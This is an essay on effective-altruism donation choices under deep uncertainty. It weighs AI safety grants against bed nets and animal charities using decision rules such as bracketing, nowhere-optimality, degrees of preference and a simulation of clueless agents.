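| 50.1% | 4 times | 0.1 times |
| 51% | 40 times | 1.2 times |
| 55% | 200 times | 6 times |
| 75% | 1,000 times | 30 times |
| 100% | 2,000 times | 60 times |

Slight optimism is enough to make AI the best use of the next dollar, as long as the grants do lower the risk. In the simple two-cause model, giving AI nearly all the money requires AI to lead by a factor of 190. Reaching that lead takes about 55% optimism at the original returns, and no degree of optimism is enough at the lower returns.

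The confidence required also depends on how many people are still to come. The preprint calls the future's value astronomical if it is worth at least 10¹⁴ good lives. With 10¹⁸ people to come, a 50.01% chance that the future will be good is enough to reach that figure, but with 10¹⁶ people it takes a 51% chance. Under Geruso and Spears's long-run population projections, the future's value falls short of that figure even if the future is certain to be good.

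The strong form is hard to believe. Most people try to make their own lives go well, and very few try to create misery for its own sake, so utopias and dystopias don't look symmetrical. The preprint replies that wild and farmed animals may suffer more than they enjoy, that digital minds could greatly outnumber people, and that natural selection can favour painful feelings. These are good reasons to lower g, but they don't show that it is exactly 50%. Someone who finds them very convincing should set g below 50%, where preventing extinction does harm. A donor who thinks the evidence supports no single figure for g shares DiGiovanni's position and can't compare the options.

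*Axiological Cluelessness* accepts Greaves and MacAskill's point that preventing a bad AI lock-in can improve a future that will exist anyway. But it argues that if the future has zero or negative value on average, only work that prevents vast suffering still has astronomical value. It also argues that such work may be harder than saving lives now.

### Putting suffering first

Some altruists give suffering more weight than happiness. Suppose nine-tenths of future experience is happy and a tenth is equally intense suffering. The future is good on balance if the two count equally, neutral if suffering counts nine times as much, and bad if it counts for more. To someone who cares only about suffering, preventing human extinction looks harmful unless people would reduce suffering elsewhere.

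This outlook can still support a focus on AI. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* lists several ways AI could lead to suffering on a huge scale, including wars fought with AI, the expansion of factory farming and the creation of artificial minds that can suffer. Any of these could last if harmful values get locked in.

It is hard to know whether work on AI will help or harm. Better alignment makes AI more useful to whoever controls it, including people who want to misuse it. It may also raise the risk of perverse instantiation, in which a system carries out its instructions in a way that nobody wanted. An AI that almost shares our values might fill the world with minds and get something important wrong, causing suffering that an AI with no interest in minds would have little reason to create. According to the essay, it is also hard to judge whether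 pausing AI would help. The essay tentatively recommends taking AI seriously without letting it dominate other causes, and suggests work that could be useful in many futures, such as research on artificial suffering and on how AI systems can cooperate.

Two donors who both put AI first may want different grants, and a grant that one values for preventing extinction may look harmful to the other.

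### The same test for nets and animals

Doubts about whether work helps or harms apply to other causes as well. DiGiovanni thinks that the unintended effects of donations to the Against Malaria Foundation also matter more than the intended ones. With 10¹⁴ future people, changing the probability of extinction by 2 in 100 billion matters as much as the 2,000 or so lives that $10 million of nets saves. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the same sum spent on AI should change that probability by one in ten million. If the nets accidentally change it by more than a 5,000th of that amount, this effect outweighs all the lives they save.

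Judgments about animal charities have also changed. In 2025 Vasco Grilo wrote that donating to the Shrimp Welfare Project, which gets farms to stun shrimp before killing them, was robustly beneficial in expectation. About six months later he said he had been a bit overconfident and no longer knew whether stunning shrimp raises or lowers total welfare, again because of the uncertain effects on soil animals.

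| Work | Evidence for the intended effect | What could reverse the total |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | Many good studies show fewer deaths | Population change, more demand for farmed meat, effects on extinction risk |
| Cage-free campaigns | Estimates run from 2 to 44 hens helped per dollar | Changes in feed and land use that affect soil animals |
| AI safety research | Tests show whether a method works on present models | Faster AI, complacent companies, a worse future in place of a takeover |

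Researchers have measured bed nets' effect on child survival, so only the later consequences are unclear. Nobody has shown that a typical grant for AI work achieves even its intended effect of making a catastrophe less likely. An AI-first donor can answer that a grant aimed at extinction risk should affect that risk more predictably than a bed net does. That seems right for a well-chosen grant, but the early warnings about AGI were also aimed at that risk.

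## How to choose when confidence is weak

A donor who can't tell whether AI grants do more good than harm still has to give the $10 million away, keep it, or spend it on finding out more. There are several rules for making this choice, and they lead to very different splits between AI and other causes.

Some of the newest work comes from a competition. Tremlett and Aldred (2026, *Announcing*) invited Effective Altruism Forum essays on DiGiovanni's unawareness argument. They offered $7,000 in ordinary prizes and an "outlier prize" of up to $50,000 for a solution to cluelessness or a decisive critique. The competition received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley took first place, and Magnus Vinding shared second with a writer using the name Impartial Partially. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who has written about cluelessness with DiGiovanni.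 They saw promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds, so they did not award the outlier prize. DiGiovanni was judging critiques of his own argument, which is a reason to read the judges' objections as well as their verdict.

### Bracketing

Donors who are unsure about the distant effects of a gift often go by the effects they understand. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) turned this habit into a precise rule. They divide the world into beneficiaries, which can be people, short stretches of people's lives, or regions of space and time. For each beneficiary, the donor compares two options under every reasonable assignment of probabilities. The donor then sets aside the beneficiaries for whom the better option depends on which assignment is used.

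Their example is Mogensen's choice between bed nets and Make-A-Wish. A gift of nets is worth 10 to the child it saves, and a wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it. Future generations gain 50 if the world's resources last and lose 100 if they run out. The chance of running out is 30% after a gift to Make-A-Wish, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% after a gift of nets, since saving lives may increase the population. The total expected value is 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the nets, so maximality doesn't rank them. Bracketing sets aside the effects on future generations and favors the nets, because 10 is more than 1.

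If a donor has no idea whether an AI grant raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe, they have to set aside everyone the grant affects only through that risk, including people alive today. The children saved by nets still count, so all $10 million goes to nets. If the donor is confident that the grant protects people alive today and has no idea only about its effect on later generations, they should choose the option that does more for people alive today, which can sometimes be AI.

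Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours near-term causes in practice, though not by definition, because we usually understand near effects better. Longtermists answer that a lock-in would make the distant future predictable. But a donor can know that a lock-in would be bad without knowing which grants make it less likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, for example, and research on new pathogens could help someone build a weapon.

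The rule has two versions. Bottom-up bracketing considers each person separately, ignores those for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. Top-down bracketing finds the largest groups of people for which it is clear which option is better in total, and chooses an option if it is better for all of those groups. Suppose grant A gives Ann 1 unit of benefit and gives 10 to either Ben or Cara, depending on a fact the donor knows nothing about. Grant B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cara would get nothing from A. The donor can't tell which grant is better for Ben or which is better for Cara, so a bottom-up donor considers only Ann and chooses A. Yet A always does 11 units of good and B always does 20. A top-down donor compares the totals for all three people and chooses B, which is why Kollin and colleagues prefer that version.

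Impartial Partially's essay, *Bottom-up bracketing: A person-centered response to cluelessness*, defends the other version, arguing that reasons to help come from individuals and that only Ann has a clear complaint about either choice. In the comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, Mogensen replied that this depends on how we pick people out. If we invent the name Twiggy for whoever would get 20 from B, A is certain to be worse for Twiggy. The reply matters for AI because we can describe most of the people a safety grant would save only in this way, as whoever would otherwise have died.

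Both versions can also rank three options in a circle, because each comparison sets aside different people. If nets, AI and animal welfare formed such a circle, none would come first, and the choice rule that Kollin and colleagues suggest would let the donor pick any of them. To stop anyone exploiting the circle through a series of trades, they have the donor first discard every plan that is worse in total than another on all the assignments, then bracket only among the rest. They admit that this may go wrong when the donor could gather more information.

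DiGiovanni, a co-author of the paper, doubts that the best-founded versions of bracketing will guide action at all. Nets change who is born. If never existing counts as zero welfare, nets clearly benefit people who will live happily only if the nets arrive, and clearly harm people who would have lived happily only without them. Neither group drops out of the calculation, so the donor must still add up unknown numbers of winners and losers.

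Treating regions of space and time as the beneficiaries avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on where the boundaries go. If the Congo over the next 20 years is a single region, it contains soil insects as well as children, and doubt about the insects could exclude the children from consideration too.

### Options that a coin toss beats

Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, accepts that a donor may have no single probability for a claim, and looks for options the donor can still reject. In a simplified version of his example, Grant A saves 10 lives if some claim is true and none if it is false. Grant B does the reverse, and Grant C saves 4 lives either way. The donor has no idea how likely the claim is, so neither A nor B is clearly better than C. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B saves 5 lives in expectation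 whether the claim is true or false. The coin toss therefore beats C whatever the claim's probability, so the donor can reject C.

C is also never the best of the three, because at any probability either A or B has an expected value of at least 5. Thornley calls such options nowhere-optimal. Under standard assumptions, any nowhere-optimal option is worse than some random mixture of the other options. If that is right, total consequences do justify some preferences, which DiGiovanni denies. Thornley's rule forbids choosing a nowhere-optimal option and permits any option that is the single best on at least one reasonable assignment of probabilities. The simplest way to follow it is to maximise expected value using the probabilities you would give if forced to name numbers.

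In the earlier example, where an AI grant has a 40% to 70% chance of helping, nets are best below 60% and the AI grant is best above it, so the donor may choose either. Adding a second AI grant can rule out nets. Suppose a grant to promote a pause saves 10,000 lives if pausing is the right policy and causes 4,000 deaths if racing is, and a grant to promote racing does the reverse. A donor who tosses a coin between them, or gives half the money to each, saves 3,000 lives in expectation, compared with 2,000 for nets. Nets are then nowhere-optimal, even though the donor has no idea which policy is right.

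This works only because the possible gain from each grant is larger than the possible loss. If they were equal, funding bed nets would be permissible again.

It isn't clear how much the rule excludes in practice. Thornley's example was a $5 gift to Make-A-Wish. Reflection is unlikely to show that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01, so he judged the gift nowhere-optimal. A reader pointed out that $5 could still tie for best, and Thornley conceded that his test fails. He now asks whether careful reflection could make an option look at least as good as every alternative. He thinks the gift fails this test too, but admits that the test is much harder to apply.

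Clifton mainly objects that being best on one assignment is very weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI lab could be the best choice on one assignment and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. He wouldn't let such weak support override other moral views. He also dislikes the coin toss, because once the coin has landed, the donor no longer has any reason to prefer the chosen grant to C. Thornley answers that his rule never recommends tossing the coin, and that he uses the toss only to show what is wrong with C.

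The rule is very permissive about how to split money between causes. A donor who gives everything to AI and one who gives everything to nets may both be following it. But it offers little support for dividing money between the two, because a mixture of two options is never the single best choice unless returns fall as a cause receives more money.

### Degrees of preference

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that maximality is all-or-nothing. For example, an action might prevent a whole group from being tortured for life, but might instead add a nanosecond of torture. Under maximality, doing nothing is just as permissible as acting, yet a tiny piece of evidence that ruled out the extra nanosecond would make the action obligatory. Vinding proposes that preferences come in degrees, as beliefs do.

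He offers a simple measure as an illustration. If one option is better on every assignment, the donor fully prefers it. Otherwise the degree of preference for A over B is

(midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

If A's expected value lies between −2 and 6, and B's between −1 and 1, the midpoints are 2 and 0 and the half-widths are 4 and 1. Dividing the difference between the midpoints by the sum of the half-widths gives 2/5, a moderate preference for A.

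The next table applies the measure to the donor's choice. The first row uses the AI grant with a 40% to 70% chance of helping. The other rows add long-run effects, using the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future people and invented ranges. The assumption in those rows is that spending $10 million on nets might raise or lower the risk of extinction by up to one in a billion.

| AI grant, lives saved | Nets, lives saved | Preference for AI |
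|---|---|---|
| −2,000 to 4,000 | 2,000 | −0.33 |
| −8 million to 10 million | −98,000 to 102,000 | 0.11 |
| −10 million to 8 million | −98,000 to 102,000 | −0.11 |

Once long-run effects count, the 2,000 lives that nets save barely affect the result, and the choice depends on which end of the AI range is further from zero. Vinding suggests letting the strength of the preference influence how much to wager. A preference of 0.11 would then justify favouring AI, but hardly giving it almost the whole budget. He doesn't say how to convert the measure into budget shares.

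The judges doubted that anyone could use it. Clifton thinks the edges of our ranges are so fuzzy that we couldn't say which option is better, even to some degree, and DiGiovanni sees no reason to think the good end of a range is longer than the bad end. Vinding replied that the arguments for the best strategies are stronger than the arguments against them. Lewis and DiGiovanni have much the same disagreement about best guesses rather than the ends of a range.

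Clifton also showed that something neither option affects can change which option the measure favours. Suppose A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 on four assignments, and B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's range is −1 to 1 and B's is −2 to 0, so the measure favours A by 0.5. If we add an unrelated event worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 on the same assignments, A's range becomes −2 to 0 and B's becomes −1 to 1, so the measure favours B by 0.5. Vinding, who worked out these numbers in reply, thinks the switch may be defensible if we care about the range of total outcomes. But it would mean that events in a distant galaxy could determine whether we choose nets or AI, which is hard to accept. Clifton prefers to take the midpoint of the differences between the options, which avoids this problem but can rank options in a circle.

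Vinding presents the formula only as one example, and his argument against abrupt jumps doesn't depend on it. Mogensen thought the argument was worth taking seriously but wasn't sure what a degree of preference would mean, since whether to prefer A to B seems to be a yes-or-no question.

### Saving money and doing research

Vinding advises putting much of the effort into research that improves our comparisons between strategies, and into building up money and capable people that later altruists can direct as they learn more. The research would cover decision rules and unawareness itself, as well as particular interventions. He would also fund the best-supported direct work in proportion to its support. His tentative candidates include making AI systems reliably cooperative, strengthening institutions for peaceful bargaining, and reducing suffering soon in robust ways.

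The risk of saving money to give later depends on the cause. A commenter on Vinding's essay noted that waiting can make a project cheaper, as AI has done for software, but that some opportunities disappear. If the donor invests the $10 million at 5% a year for three years, it grows to about $11.6 million. If the cost of saving a child's life has risen to $15,000 by then, the money saves about 770 lives, instead of about 2,000 today. For AI, the risk is missing the period when money can still affect the transition. A donor who expects transformative AI within five years can't save for ten, unless they plan to spend the money on whatever matters afterwards.

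Research is worth paying for only if it could change the decision and is accurate enough to improve it. The AI grant in the earlier example saves 10,000 lives if it helps and loses 10,000 if it backfires. Suppose the donor can first spend a tenth of the money on research, then fund AI if the result is favourable and nets if it isn't. The table gives the expected lives saved.

| Chance that the AI grant helps | Nets | AI grant | Research that is always right | Research that is right 60% of the time |
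|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2,000 | −2,000 | 4,680 | 940 |
| 60% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,120 | 2,660 |
| 70% | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,840 | 3,530 |

Research that is always right beats both nets and the AI grant in every row, so even a donor who follows maximality should buy it. Research that is right 60% of the time is worse than nets in the first row and worse than the AI grant in the last, so that donor can't rank it against either. Nobody knows how accurate research on the long-run effects of AI grants would be.

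DiGiovanni doubts that saving and research avoid the problem. Any particular way of building up resources has side effects, and these could change the chance of a good or bad lock-in by more than the resources would. Vinding thinks this weakens the case for saving and research but doesn't defeat it.

*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* calls it very strange that we could be clueless even about whether to learn, when learning helps with nearly every other goal. It acknowledges that the matter is less obvious than it first seemed, since new information can widen a range of probabilities as well as narrow it.

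The opposite policy has a drawback too. A commenter on Clifton's *Bracketing cluelessness* (2025), an informal account of the paper, worried that people who bracket will leave high-stakes problems to others who are willing to guess, make mistakes and learn from them. If all AI funders moved their money to bed nets, they would also stop learning which safety methods work.

### A simulation of clueless agents

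dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, tested that worry with simulated agents. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, while dan.pandori chose the line of criticism and reproduced the results.

In the first model an agent has 500 turns. On each it can try one of ten projects, about half of them harmful, or take a safe option worth nothing. The values of the projects come from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and trying a project gives a noisy reading of its value. Three of the agents work as follows:

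- The precise agent has a single set of probabilities and acts on them.
- The defaulter has a wide range of probabilities, and tries a project only if its worst-case estimate is above zero.
- The free-picker has the same wide range, but chooses at random among all the options that nothing clearly beats.

Over 300 runs, the precise agent earned about 661 on average and the free-picker about 670, which is no real difference. The defaulter earned zero. Its ranges were wide, so it never tried anything, and the ranges therefore stayed wide. The free-picker began with eleven options it couldn't rank and ended with one.

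In a second model, the agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values and gets no feedback. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin.

In the third model, an agent can stay home and earn 1 per turn, or explore an unfamiliar field once. With probability *p*, the field yields 2 per turn from then on. Otherwise the agent loses 50 and goes home. Over 10 turns, exploring is better only if *p* is above 84%, but over 500 turns the threshold drops to 9%. An agent who knows only that *p* is between 15% and 90% should explore if it has 500 turns, since exploring is better across that whole range. With 250 turns, the threshold is 17%, which falls inside the range, so the agent can't rank the two options.

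DiGiovanni objected that he had never recommended inaction by default, that learning about some new considerations isn't the same as learning about all those that could reverse the verdict, and that nobody knows how many turns we have. The second objection seems the most important for AI, because the simulated agents get readings of what they care about, while AI funders get no such readings of long-run effects. The second model is therefore the better match for those effects.

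The third model also assumes that an agent can survive a bad result and return home. If a bad result ended the game, exploring for 500 turns would be worthwhile only if *p* were above about 52%, and no number of turns would bring that threshold below 50%. Most AI grants are too small to cause a result we couldn't recover from by themselves, but a policy that sped up AI development might, so the advice to act and learn is much weaker for such a policy.

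### Falling back on other moral reasons

If impartial consequences don't settle the choice, a donor can turn to other moral reasons that DiGiovanni's argument doesn't affect, such as keeping promises and helping people in need. Thornley agrees that donors can use these reasons to choose between options his rule permits, and that the reasons can sometimes justify an option it forbids. Worldview diversification also allows for them.

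Not all of these reasons favor buying bed nets. Compassion for a child who will otherwise die of malaria is a strong reason to pay for them, and it doesn't depend on what happens in 2200. But most people also think that it is wrong to expose others to a serious risk without their consent, and that those who create a danger should help to control it. Someone who made a fortune from an AI company may therefore have a special duty to pay for AI safety, just as the owner of a chemical plant should pay to prevent leaks. A donor whose money comes from elsewhere doesn't have this duty.

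Ordinary morality is vague about how much people must give, and seldom requires anyone to give everything to one cause. The owner of the chemical plant also can't use it to determine which safety system works. Similarly, someone can accept a duty to make AI safer and still be clueless about which grants would do so.
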